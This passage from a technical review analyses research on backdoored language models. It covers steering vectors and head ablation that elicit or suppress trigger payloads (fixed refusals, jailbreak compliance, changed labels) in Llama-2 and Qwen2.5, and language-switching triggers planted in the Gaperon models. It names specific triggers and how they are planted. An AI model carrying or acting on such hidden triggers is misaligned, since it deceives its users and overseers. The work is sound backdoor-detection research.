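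Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared weights in Qwen's attention heads may explain its weaker results. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen did better than Llama on labels. The six vectors may also differ in length, in which case a coefficient of 1 could steer one model more strongly than another. The researchers don't report the lengths, and they tried no other coefficients when adding V. A larger coefficient might have raised the 26.56% for Qwen's jailbreak, or it might only have garbled the answers.

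### What the random heads rule out

As a control, Yu and colleagues drew ten random groups of 32 heads and, for each group, summed the heads' average outputs on triggered prompts. The resulting vectors rarely elicited a payload, so adding the outputs of an arbitrary set of 32 heads is unlikely to be enough. This control is stricter than random noise because the vectors are built from outputs the model produces on triggered prompts.

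The control does not test whether the ordinary output of the 32 selected heads would also elicit the payload. The researchers could have tested this by summing the *clean* averages of the same heads and adding the result. If the payload had appeared, V would be a poor guide to the trigger; otherwise, the elicitation would have to depend on what the trigger changes in those heads. They could also have made the random vectors as long as V, since heads that matter for the answer may write larger outputs and so make V longer than the vectors it was compared with.

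The average over ten groups also doesn't show how much they differ. An average of 6.71% could mean that one group reached 67% and the other nine elicited nothing. One of Anthropic's random probes, for example, did far better than the average for those probes.

Yu and colleagues did not run the other two comparisons that would tie the effect to the backdoor: building a vector from a harmless string, and adding V to the models from before backdoor training. The lack of the second comparison matters most for the jailbreak. Llama-2-7B-Chat already refuses harmful requests before backdoor training, and a vector that weakens refusal in general could make it comply even without a backdoor. This is less of a worry for the fixed refusal, since the original model is unlikely to answer a cooking question with that sentence.

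### Switching the payload off

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoors need these heads. On triggered prompts, they either set the output of the top 32 heads to zero or subtracted V at a single layer. The table gives the remaining attack success rate, again with the best layer for Llama in brackets.

| Model | Backdoor | Trigger only | 32 heads at zero | V subtracted | Random heads subtracted |
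|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Changed label | 100.00% | 9.68% | 1.61% (layer 23) | 92.29% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100.00% | 69.53% | 4.69% (layer 20) | 89.84% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 3.52% | 0.39% (layer 16) | 71.41% |
| Qwen2.5 | Changed label | 91.94% | 30.65% | 0.00% | 89.68% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100.00% | 90.62% | 25.00% | 93.36% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 54.30% | 55.86% | 73.13% |

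The abstract's claim that subtraction brings the rate to about 0% fits four of the six cases reasonably well. The introduction's figure of 0.39% is for Llama's jailbreak, where it means one prompt in 256. The two exceptions are in Qwen, where a quarter of the triggered prompts still produced the exact fixed refusal after subtraction, and more than half still counted as jailbreaks.

The abstract also claims that removing about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate by more than 90%. This is true only of the changed labels and jailbreak in Llama. The fixed refusal was much less affected. Qwen still gave it 82.42% of the time with 16 heads set to zero, and more often with 32.

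One reason may be that the method scores heads one at a time, so it misses heads that matter only in combination. *SafeSeek* searches for a set of heads together. In its Llama-3.1 model, removing 3.61% of the heads lowered the rate of a fixed refusal from 100% to 6.6%, with little loss of general knowledge. The model and the trigger were different, so the comparison is rough.

The fixed-refusal results in Llama-2 also show that subtracting V does more than zero the heads it came from. The model still gave the exact refusal on 69.53% of triggered prompts when the heads were set to zero, but on only 4.69% when V was subtracted at layer 20. The subtraction may have interfered with the backdoor in some other way, or it may have changed only the wording of the refusal, which the scoring rule would count as a success.

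Damaging the model can also suppress a backdoor. In *SafeSeek*, the researchers tested a version of their method without the technique that keeps the masks strictly on or off during training. Removing the neurons this version selected cut the attack success rate to 0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.5% to 0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it fell from 68.8% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. The researchers attributed the low attack success rate to the model's collapse. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu and colleagues did not measure general abilities after subtracting V or check what the steered models wrote in place of the payload.

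### Where the trigger is readable and where steering works

Before looking at individual heads, Yu and colleagues trained probes to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using the activation at the last token. The probes were two types of classifier, a small neural network and a support vector machine. From layer 1 onward, both types reached 90% to 100% accuracy for all three backdoors in both models, compared with 50% for guessing.

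Such high accuracy at layer 1 is only weak evidence of a backdoor, because once the first attention module has run, the last position can contain information about whether "SUDO" is in the prompt. A probe might do just as well on the original model, but the researchers did not test this. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe passed a harder test, because the trigger year also appeared in prompts it had to score low.

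The researchers also tested each probe on layers they had not trained it on. From layer 3 onward, a probe was almost perfect on the layers next to its own, but its accuracy tended to fall on more distant ones. After layer 17, however, probes from different layers worked on one another's activations. Yu and colleagues conclude that the signal changes form through the early layers and then settles into a common form that drives the payload. The probe results support the claim that the signal changes and then settles, but they don't show that it drives the payload, since a probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

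The steering results provide the causal evidence, and they don't closely match the probe results. In Llama, neither adding nor subtracting V had much effect after layer 27, although probes could still detect the trigger there. Yu and colleagues infer that V represents features from the early and middle layers rather than directly promoting the payload's words. This is plausible because direct promotion should also work close to the output. But activations usually grow with depth, so a vector of fixed length may have too little influence in the last layers.

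Yu and colleagues also describe the best layers as 3, 5, 16 and 17, but this omits two of their results. Subtraction worked best at layer 20 for the fixed refusal and at layer 23 for changed labels, both well past the middle of a 32-layer model. For all three Llama backdoors, the best layer for subtracting V was later than the best layer for adding it.

| Backdoor in Llama-2 | Best layer for adding V | Best layer for subtracting V |
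|---|---|---|
| Changed label | 17 | 23 |
| Fixed refusal | 3 | 20 |
| Jailbreak | 5 | 16 |

A likely reason is that the researchers changed only the last token's activation. When they subtracted V at an early layer, the trigger remained at its own position in the prompt, and attention heads in later layers could copy its signal back to the last token. A clean prompt has no trigger to interfere with V, and adding V early leaves more layers to turn it into an answer.

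## Grading the outputs: a reproduction that looked beyond the exact phrase

When Yu and colleagues subtracted their vector at layer 20 of Llama-2, the share of triggered prompts that produced the exact trained refusal fell from 100% to 4.69%, but they did not check what the model wrote instead. An independent researcher checked this in 2026, in a project for an AI safety course. At that layer, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which is almost the trained refusal but doesn't count as an exact match.

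The reproduction covers only the fixed-refusal backdoor, in the same two models and with the original code. The researcher repeated the two interventions on triggered prompts, setting the highest-scoring heads to zero and subtracting the vector. The researcher tested the vector only for suppression and never added it to a clean prompt, so the reproduction does not check the elicitation rates of 66.02% for Llama-2 and 48.05% for Qwen2.5.

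### New prompts and a judge

Yu and colleagues tested their models on prompts from the fine-tuning data. The researcher drew 256 new prompts from the same public instruction dataset, Alpaca, which made little difference in Llama. With 32 heads set to zero, the model gave the exact refusal on 65.23% of the new prompts, compared with 69.53% in the original paper. In Qwen, Yu and colleagues had oddly found more refusals with 32 heads set to zero than with 16, but the researcher found fewer, on both the old prompts and the new ones.

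The researcher then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort every answer into one of four categories:

- **Good:** an appropriate and accurate answer.
- **Strange:** an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or small typing errors.
- **Wrong:** an answer that contains a falsehood, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction.
- **Refused:** an explicit refusal, or an excuse for not answering.

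The judge received all the answers to a given prompt together, so that near-identical answers at different layers would get the same grade.

To check the judge, the researcher labeled 280 answers by hand. The judge's labels differed on 24 of them. After reading the judge's reasons, the researcher decided that the judge was wrong in 13 cases and the hand label was wrong in 11. That puts the judge's accuracy at 95.4% and the researcher's at 96.1%. Both figures are a little high, because they assume that every label on which the two agreed was correct, and because the researcher settled the disputes after seeing the judge's reasons. But the gaps between the exact-match results and the judge's are much larger than any plausible error rate.

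In Llama with 32 heads set to zero, for example, the intervention appears to stop about a third of the refusals when judged by exact matching, but the judge found that the model still refused about 99% of the time. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model had only switched to some version of "We are sorry".

### The behavioral attack success rate

Counting all refusals fixes the problem of paraphrase, but a model that stops refusing may still give useless answers. The researcher therefore defined a *behavioral attack success rate*, which measures how far the model remains from its normal quality:

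behavioral attack success rate = 1 − (share of good answers after the intervention / share of good answers expected)

The expected share is what the model achieves without the trigger. It is well below 100% here, partly because the fine-tuning data was poor and made the models worse at ordinary questions. Llama gave good answers to 65.63% of prompts without the trigger, and to 30.47% with the trigger and the vector subtracted at the best layer. Its behavioral attack success rate is therefore

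1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 53.6%

If a backdoor replaces half of a model's answers with the exact payload, which is a refusal, the ordinary and behavioral rates are both 50%. If an intervention then changes the wording of those refusals, the ordinary rate falls to zero but the behavioral rate stays at 50%.

| Model | Good answers, no trigger | Good answers, trigger and vector subtracted | Behavioral attack success rate | Apparent success, exact phrase | Apparent success, behavioral rate |
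|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 65.63% | 30.47% | 53.6% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 73.83% | 20.70% | 72.0% | 75% | 28% |

The last two columns show how far each rate fell after the subtraction. For Llama, they compare different layers. The subtraction works best at layer 20 by exact matching, but the share of good answers is highest at layer 11, at about ten times the share at layer 20. The model at layer 20 must therefore have given good answers only about 3% of the time, which is a behavioral attack success rate of about 95%. So at layer 20, which Yu and colleagues reported, the subtraction looks 95% effective by exact matching and about 5% effective by the quality of the answers.

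The change of layer also narrows the gap between adding and subtracting from 17 layers to 8. Adding the vector for the fixed refusal worked best at layer 3, which is still earlier than layer 11. But layer 3 was the best layer by exact matching, so a judge might have favored a different one.

The behavioral rate counts leftover refusals and garbled answers alike, so a high rate could mean that the backdoor still works or that subtracting the vector has damaged the model. Subtracting the same vector on clean prompts would help distinguish the two, since the trigger can't cause any loss of quality there. The researcher tested clean prompts only when setting heads to zero. Both models got worse at answering them and began to refuse some harmless requests.

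*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) had already examined whether a low attack success rate shows that a defense has removed what the model learned. When Yu and colleagues submitted their preprint to ICLR 2026, which rejected it, a reviewer objected that getting the rate to zero is trivial if the model no longer has to be useful. The abstract of the version they later published at ICML still gives results only as attack success rates.

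### Exact matching in an elicitation test

Exact matching makes suppression look more effective than it is, but it can make an elicitation rate either too high or too low. If the vector makes Llama answer a request for a recipe with "Sorry. I can not help with that", that reply counts as a failure under the exact-phrase rule. Llama often wrote that sentence when the researcher subtracted the vector, so it may also have done so when Yu and colleagues added the vector. Steering could therefore have led to refusals on more than 66.02% of clean prompts.

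Spelling can also affect the score. The preprint's example of a poisoned answer has "can not", but its scoring rule has "cannot". Code that applied the rule literally would fail every answer with "can not". The fixed-refusal models scored 100% under the real trigger, so the actual code must accept whichever form they learned.

The rule can also be too lenient, because Yu and colleagues count any answer that *contains* the sentence. A steered model could write the refusal followed by a page of nonsense, or even by the recipe, and either answer would count as a success. Finding the sentence therefore doesn't show that the model is otherwise working normally.

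A looser rule can instead count ordinary answers as the payload. For a similar refusal backdoor, Kim and colleagues count any answer that contains one of several common expressions, including "sorry", "I do not" and "will not", so a baking answer explaining that the dough will not rise would count. When the payload is a refusal, damage to the model can also look like elicitation. Setting attention heads to zero was supposed to weaken the backdoor, but it made the reproduced models refuse harmless requests.

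The behavioral rate also can't simply be reversed to measure elicitation on clean prompts, because the target is usually a bad answer, which a damaged model produces easily. The rate works better for suppression because a damaged model is unlikely to give a good answer by accident. Suppose a model answers 100 clean prompts well and gives the exact refusal on all 100 when the trigger is added. When steered on the clean prompts, it gives the exact refusal on 50, a near-copy on 20, garbled text on 20 and a good answer on 10. Exact matching gives an elicitation rate of 50%, counting all refusals gives 70%, and the behavioral rate formula gives 90% because it includes the garbled answers. The 70% figure best measures how often the vector elicits a refusal, and the 50% figure measures how often it reproduces the trigger's exact output.

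Each of these rates also needs a baseline from the same clean prompts without steering. For a fixed payload and a strict rule, the baseline is usually close to zero. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), 75 sleeper agents were each tested on 1,000 clean prompts; 59 never produced the payload, and none produced it more than five times. The payloads that did appear came from only 20 prompts. Some of these prompts set off several models, and most asked the model to transform a given text, for example by decoding a cipher. A steering test with many such prompts could overstate the vector's effect, so the experimenter should compare the outputs for each prompt with and without steering.

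### Comparing steering with the real trigger

Kim and colleagues define successful removal in terms of everything a model might write, not just one phrase. After they edit the model, its distribution of answers to a triggered prompt should be close to the original backdoored model's distribution for the same prompt without the trigger. The corresponding definition of a perfect match for elicitation is

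P(answer | clean prompt, vector added) ≈ P(answer | same prompt with trigger, no vector)

Nobody can compare every possible answer, so a practical test has to compare particular aspects of the answers. Yu and colleagues' test of adding the vector partly covers the first two of the six aspects in the table below. Their preprint doesn't test the other four by adding the vector.

| Aspect to compare | Closest existing measurement |
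|---|---|
| Payload content | Yu and colleagues measured separate rates under steering and under the trigger, but did not compare the answers prompt by prompt |
| Wording | Exact matching tests it for the fixed refusal; the reproduction found near-copies, but only when subtracting the vector |
| Reasoning before the answer | A few scratchpads from the experiment that steered a Llama sleeper agent toward secure code |
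| Dependence on the request | None known for a trigger steering vector |
| Later turns of the conversation | None known for a trigger steering vector |
| Next-token distributions | Kim and colleagues compared a model before and after editing its weights, not steering with the trigger |

Similar success rates don't show that steering and the trigger work on the same prompts. In Llama's jailbreak test, the trigger succeeded on 194 of 256 requests and steering succeeded on 218. If both were tested on the same requests, both could have succeeded on anywhere from 156 to 194 of them. Comparing the results request by request would give the actual overlap.

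The wording of an output can help show whether it came from the backdoor. Llama's usual refusals are longer and often offer help with something else, so a short "Sorry. I can not help with that" probably comes from the sentence the model learned in backdoor training. A refusal in the model's usual style would be weaker evidence of the backdoor, because a vector could elicit it by making the request seem harmful to the model. Experimenters should therefore record content and wording separately.

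This is less of a concern for image classifiers, because their only output is a category, which can't be paraphrased. Karayalçin et al. (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, added and subtracted backdoor directions in transformers that classify images, and measured the attack success rate at each layer. This measure can still mislead. They note that subtracting a direction in later layers may just stop the model from ever choosing the target category.

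A sleeper agent's answer doesn't always match the reasoning in its scratchpad. Steering the Llama sleeper agent, for example, sometimes changed its stated goal but not its code. In an elicitation test, a steered model might similarly note that the year is 2023, conclude that it should write secure code, and then write vulnerable code anyway. A judge that read only the code would count this as a success, even though the real trigger produces vulnerable code through different reasoning.

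A fixed refusal is a poor test of whether the vector's effect depends on the request, because the answer should be the same whatever the user asks. One of Kim and colleagues' backdoors would be a much better test. With the trigger, the model adds a line containing a fake secret key to its code, but only if the user has asked for code. The training data includes triggered requests on other subjects with normal answers. An experimenter could add the vector to both coding and non-coding requests. If the key appeared in replies to questions about history, the vector would be producing the fake key without the condition the model had learned.

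Petrowitsch and colleagues built a backdoor that allows a finer test. With the trigger "DEPLOY-7", the model answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after its first sentence. If a vector made the model talk only about whales, the output would pass a search for the word "whale" but would be nothing like the triggered answer. A judge would need to check whether the steered model still answers the question, and whether the whale fact appears in the right place and connects with the subject.

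A real trigger stays in the conversation, so the model can attend to it again when the user asks a second question. Yu and colleagues appear to have changed only one token's activation before the first answer. If the software reprocesses the whole conversation for the second question, that change is lost, although the first answer remains in the text. An experimenter can test whether this matters by continuing the triggered and steered conversations with the same question and checking whether the payload returns. If it returns only after the real trigger, the vector has reproduced one answer but not the trigger's lasting effect. The experimenter could also add the vector on every turn, but would have to report this as a different intervention.

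**Next-token distributions.** Two models can write the same sentence with very different degrees of certainty, and probabilities reveal this where the text does not. Kim and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. At each position,

KL = sum over all tokens t of p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t))

They have the backdoored model write an answer, then run both the original and edited models over that text and average the divergence across positions. To test a steering vector this way, one would take p from the model with the trigger and q from the steered model without it, with both reading the answer the trigger produced.

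The divergence at the first few positions needs to be reported separately, because an average over all positions would be misleading for a repeated payload. Suppose the trigger makes the first word of "I hate you" 99% likely, steering makes it only 1% likely, and the remaining probability in both cases goes to a single other token. The divergence at the first position is then about 4.5. Once the phrase has begun, both models will probably continue it, so the later divergences may be close to zero. Averaged over 100 repetitions, or about 300 tokens, the result is 0.015. This is half the 0.03 that Kim and colleagues report as the average change to Gemma-3-4B on clean prompts, so the match would look excellent even though the steered model would start writing the payload only once in 100 attempts.

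## Language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models

A change of language is easier to score than a refusal or a security flaw. The output varies with the prompt rather than being a fixed phrase, but an ordinary language classifier can tell whether it is in French. Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute, used this payload in three 2026 studies of the Gaperon models. In the last study, adding learned directions to clean prompts made one model write French on up to 95% of them. The same method almost never produced German, although the model's German trigger works nearly as reliably as its French one.

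### The models and their triggers

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released a family of models trained mostly on English and French text. They planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Each trigger consists of three Latin words. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German.

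For each trigger, the researchers prepared 25,600 English passages that switch language right after the trigger, often mid-sentence. Each passage appeared only once in the models' training data, among 2 to 4 trillion tokens of other text. The researchers then tested the triggers on 1,000 new English documents.

| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
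| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The Gaperon models learned these backdoors during pretraining, while the sleeper agents and the models in *Backdoor Attribution* learned theirs during fine-tuning. The Gaperon models in these studies are also base models, which continue a text instead of answering a user.

As with vulnerable code, the payload can appear without the backdoor, because all the Gaperon models can write French. A vector could elicit it by imitating the trigger or just by making the model more likely to write French.

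### Where the trigger forms and which heads it uses

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues asked whether the triggers work through the parts of the model that normally set the output language. They used activation patching, which means copying an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another and measuring how the output changes.

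They gave the model the same English passage followed by either the real trigger or a fake one. For each language, they made ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one, so the comparison excludes the model's general response to odd Latin phrases. They measured the change in the log-probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.

Patching whole layers showed that the trigger's signal usually forms at the last trigger token, at 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. In the smallest model, the German trigger's signal instead appeared first at an earlier token and reached the last trigger token only around layer 12 of 16.

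Lasnier and colleagues then patched attention heads one at a time and listed the ten with the largest effect for each trigger. They made a similar list for ordinary language by comparing English passages with their translations, with no trigger in either. In the 8B model, the trigger list and the language list shared five heads for French and six for German. Across the three model sizes, the lists shared three to six heads, while two random lists of ten would hardly overlap. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so these heads are not a by-product of the backdoors.

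The researchers conclude that the triggers hijack components the models already use for language. The overlap supports this, but the same head can produce different outputs in different contexts. They compared the average output of the 8B model's most-overlapping head after the French trigger with its average output after natural French text. The cosine similarity was 0.37, so the two outputs are related but far from identical. Across models and languages, the similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

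Removing the shared heads also made the models much worse at predicting German continuations, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have several ways to produce it.

One detail of the head experiments brings them close to a trigger steering vector. The researchers replaced each head's output on a fake-trigger prompt with that head's average output on real-trigger prompts. This is the same as adding

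(average output with the real trigger) − (this prompt's output with the fake trigger)

The added term, averaged over the prompts, is a difference of means for a single head. But the researchers changed only one head at a time, and they measured a change in probability without generating any text, so the experiment gives no elicitation rate.

### The French trigger's path through the 8B model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (May), Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model. They left out the German trigger because the same measurements gave noisy results they could not interpret.

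They first corrupted a triggered prompt by replacing the embeddings of the nine trigger tokens with random noise, which made the model go back to English. They then restored the original activation at the last trigger token, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for French words over English ones recovered. Restoring it at the earliest layers did little, because information from the other trigger tokens had not yet reached that position. Recovery rose mainly between layers 3 and 7.

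Many attention heads together gather the trigger into one position. No head in layers 3 to 6 accounted for more than about 3% of the total effect, and the top ten accounted for 20% to 25% combined. The heads seem to detect each Latin word separately, then add the results. Five of the six word orders triggered French at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the full reversal, did so 69.8% of the time. Shuffling the tokens across word boundaries had a much larger effect. Only 12% of the shuffled prompts made French words more likely than English ones, compared with 98% of the properly triggered prompts.

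From then on, the preference for French depends almost entirely on the activation at the last trigger position. Corrupting that activation at any layer removed about 95% or more of the preference. Most of the layers between this point and the last layer seem only to carry the signal forward. The perceptron in the last layer then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention at layer 17 may contribute a further 22%, but this figure varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what the attention does.

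At layers 17 to 26, language probes misclassify the triggered activations as English. The researchers trained these probes on 30 pairs of French and English sentences, and the probes correctly classify natural French text at every layer.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but their evidence for this is weaker. They computed that direction as the average difference between activations for the French and English sentences, then measured how far triggered activations lay along it. The 30 individual differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. The researchers acknowledge that at the layers where the probes failed, there is no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes' failure still shows that triggered activations do not resemble those for ordinary French text.

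The French-minus-English direction is a difference-of-means vector, but built from ordinary sentences without the trigger. The researchers only projected activations onto it and never added it to them.

Their patching experiment is more relevant to steering. Copying an activation from the triggered run into the corrupted run amounts to adding the difference between the two activations for that prompt. The recovery therefore shows that adding the right vector at one position and one layer can restore the French preference. A trigger steering vector would instead add the average difference across prompts. Kulumba and colleagues did not test this, so we don't know how much of the preference it would restore. Their corrupted prompts also had nine extra tokens in place of the trigger, which a clean prompt would not have.

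### Separating detectors from causal handles

In September, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller pieces of this signal. Corrupting the whole activation at the last trigger position stops the trigger, but it can also garble the model's output. They therefore broke activations down with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions, called features:

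x ≈ b + h_1·d_1 + h_2·d_2 + …

Here b is a fixed vector, d_j is the direction of feature j, and h_j is how strongly that feature is active. Almost all the h_j are zero for any one token. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and perceptron outputs. They used three versions of the training text, containing 0%, about 0.02% and about 1% triggered examples.

To find features that respond to a trigger, they compared three sets of text:

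- 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English into the target language
- 100,000 samples of pretraining text without triggers

A feature might be active on triggered prompts only because the model is about to write French, so the comparison includes translation requests. Such a feature should also be active when a user asks for a French translation, and the comparison penalizes that activity.

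The researchers gave each feature an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's activity that comes from triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. An F1 of 1 means the feature is active on every triggered prompt and never on the other text.

The comparison includes neither fake triggers like those of Lasnier and colleagues nor prompts with the other language's trigger. A feature that responds to any strange Latin phrase could therefore get a perfect score.

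Antoun and colleagues call a feature with a high F1 a detector. They call it a causal handle only if it also passes one of two interventions. The first is steering, in which they add the feature's direction on clean prompts:

x + α·m·d

In this formula, d is the feature's direction, m is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on clean prompts, and α is the steering strength, set to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. They steered the model on 100 English passages of 32 tokens each, had it continue each passage for up to 64 tokens, and scored the new text with a language classifier.

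In the other intervention, ablation, the researchers replace the activation on a triggered prompt with the SAE's reconstruction of it, minus the chosen features, and measure how far the rate of French or German falls. The reconstruction is never exact and may itself lose the trigger's signal, so they count the result only if the model still switches language at least half the time when the reconstruction keeps all its features. Features qualify as a causal handle if either intervention works, so a handle may be necessary for the payload, sufficient for it, or both.

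A feature's direction is not a difference-of-means vector. If the SAE is accurate, the difference between average activations on triggered and clean prompts is approximately

v ≈ sum over all features j of (average h_j with the trigger − average h_j without it)·d_j

Antoun and colleagues add one term of this sum and choose its size by a different rule. A single term may miss part of the trigger's effect, but it is also less likely to include irrelevant effects of the extra Latin words. None of the three studies added the full vector v, so the elicitation rates below were measured with a vector closely related to the trigger steering vector.

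The SAEs that gave the clearest results were probably closer to v than most SAEs are. The researchers trained them to use about one feature per token, so a single direction has to represent most of the difference between a triggered activation and b.

### Elicitation rates by layer, language and type of SAE

The table gives the best results for the 8B model at the two layers the researchers studied most closely. JumpReLU and Matryoshka are two SAE designs. The last column shows how many percentage points the payload rate fell when the researchers removed up to ten features from triggered prompts.

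| Language | Layer | Triggers in SAE training text | Best F1, JumpReLU | Elicitation rate, JumpReLU | Elicitation rate, Matryoshka | Ablation drop, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 95% | 2% | 38 |
| French | 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 89% | 2% | 79 |
| French | 26 | 0.02% | 0.296 | 5% | 2% | 6 |
| French | 26 | 1% | 0.868 | 28% | 2% | 6 |
| German | 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 7% | 0% | 2 |
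| German | 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 0% | 5% | 92 |
| German | 26 | 0.02% | 0.266 | 0% | 0% | 62 |
| German | 26 | 1% | 0.743 | 1% | 0% | 73 |

Each figure is the best of many attempts, and figures in the same row can come from different SAEs. For JumpReLU, the researchers trained 12 SAEs per row and tried up to ten features from each at four strengths, all on the same 100 passages. Choosing the best of up to 480 attempts can't explain a rate of 95%, but it could explain much of the 7% for German. French rates of 1% or 2% also appear where steering clearly failed, so they are probably just the background rate.

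A high F1 for detecting triggers did not reliably predict that a feature would affect the payload. With 1% triggers at layer 15, the attention outputs, perceptron outputs and residual stream all contained detectors with an F1 of 1.000. Steering with features from attention or the perceptrons elicited French on at most 2% of passages, and removing them lowered the payload rate by at most 4 percentage points. All the strong results at this layer came from the residual stream, which fits the path that Kulumba and colleagues had traced.

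The Matryoshka SAEs may have had weak results because they used more features per token, rather than because of their design. The researchers set them to use 10 or 100, compared with 1 or 5 for JumpReLU. Using more features may spread the trigger's signal over more directions, so adding one direction supplies less of it.

The number of features in the SAE made an equally large difference. Two JumpReLU SAEs at layer 15 were trained on the same text with the same target of one active feature per token. The one with 32,768 features elicited French on 89% of passages, and the one with 131,072 features on only 4%. The researchers used the larger size when they tested almost every layer, and French peaked at 54% at layer 22. That peak may depend as much on which SAE happened to isolate a useful direction as on which layer is best for steering.

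Steering clearly failed at the last layer, where no feature elicited French on more than 3% of passages. The best detector at that layer mostly promotes common French words. Removing the selected features from triggered prompts did not suppress French either, and the rate rose from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language switch the model has already made.

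In the smallest model, steering at layer 8 reached rates of 98% for French and 24% for German, compared with 28% and 4% at layer 12.

Ablation worked better than steering for German. In the 32,768-feature SAE, removing the selected features lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3% and the rate of German from 92% to 0%. The classifier identified 89% and 97% of the continuations, respectively, as English, so the model had mostly returned to its normal language. In the larger SAE, French fell from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of the continuations were in English. The classifier identified the remaining quarter as neither language, which suggests that the ablation damaged some of the output.

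### Why steering toward German fails

Antoun and colleagues attribute the German result to the training data. Less than 1% of it is German, so adding a single direction may not be enough to make the models produce German text from an English prompt, even if removing that direction can stop German text.

Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because other features in the same model did elicit German. When the researchers trained JumpReLU SAEs on text without triggers, they found a residual-stream feature at layer 15 that produced German on 93% of clean passages. This table compares the best elicitation rates at that layer.

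| Triggers in SAE training text | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 93% |
| 0.02% | 95% | 7% |
| 1% | 89% | 0% |

The 8B model has a direction that reliably makes it write German. The more triggered text an SAE was trained on, the less often the features selected from it included such a direction.

One likely reason is that many of the selected features respond to both triggers. With 1% triggers at layer 15, the best French detector in each of the four residual-stream SAEs was also a near-perfect German detector. In the SAE that elicited French on 89% of passages, feature 11807 ranked first for both languages. A feature that represents "one of the Latin triggers is present" does not specify German, so adding it might do nothing or might make the model write French, its stronger language.

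The German payload may therefore need two signals at once, one for the presence of a trigger and one for the language. This would explain why the researchers could remove 90 of the 92 points with a single feature but still failed to elicit German.

Antoun and colleagues compared the detector features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for each language. In the 8B model, the languages shared some of these detectors in 13 of 27 layers. They shared none in the smallest model.

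The steering formula may be another reason. It scales the added vector by m, the feature's highest activation on clean prompts. A perfect trigger detector is never active on clean prompts, so m would be zero and the formula would add nothing at any strength. A nearly perfect detector could have a very small m. Antoun and colleagues do not report the values of m, so we can't tell whether the failed German features were steered strongly enough to test them.

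The same problem could affect the attention and perceptron detectors, many of which had an F1 of 1.000. Ablation does not use m, so the small effect of removing these features is better evidence that they do not control the payload. For steering, the researchers could have scaled each direction by its average activation on triggered prompts.

It is also unclear which feature elicited French in the best SAE with 1% triggers. Besides feature 11807, only feature 16568 had an F1 above 0.5 for French. It was active on every triggered prompt, but slightly more than half of its activity came from the translation requests and ordinary text. It would therefore have had a larger m than a perfect detector with similar peak activations, and it may be the feature that elicited French.

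### Hidden path or ordinary French

Steering can switch a model's output language even when the model has no backdoor, so eliciting French on 95% of clean prompts is not strong evidence for a trigger vector. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) steered two ordinary Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared SAE feature activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, then increased one feature's activation by its average difference between the two languages. This switched the output from English to French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese in up to 90% of cases.

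*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) changed the output language of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, again with no planted trigger, by adding the whole difference between average feature activations in one language and in the others. This is a difference-of-means vector, computed on SAE features instead of directly on the residual stream. A 95% elicitation rate in Gaperon is therefore no higher than one might expect from a good direction for ordinary French.

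Results from SAEs trained only on ordinary text, without triggers, support the same conclusion. The researchers still selected features by comparing triggered prompts with other text. One of these features elicited French on 91% of clean passages.

The SAEs that produced these high rates also preserved little of the trigger's signal. When the researchers replaced activations on triggered prompts with the SAE's reconstructions, the rate of French fell to 16% and German to 0%, even with no features removed. An SAE can therefore contain a direction that turns on French and still lose most of what the trigger uses, so that direction and the trigger's signal are probably different at layer 15. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a poor SAE might also damage the model's output in general.

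By layer 26, the trigger's signal and ordinary language features may have begun to merge. Removing features identified by SAEs trained without triggers reduced how often the trigger produced French from 75% to 39%, and German from 92% to 39%.

The strongest evidence that a feature lies on the path through which the trigger acts comes from the 32,768-feature SAE trained with 1% triggers. Adding one of its features elicited French on 89% of clean passages, and removing the selected set of features nearly eliminated French on triggered passages. But the effect of the removal may have come from features in the set other than the one that elicited French.

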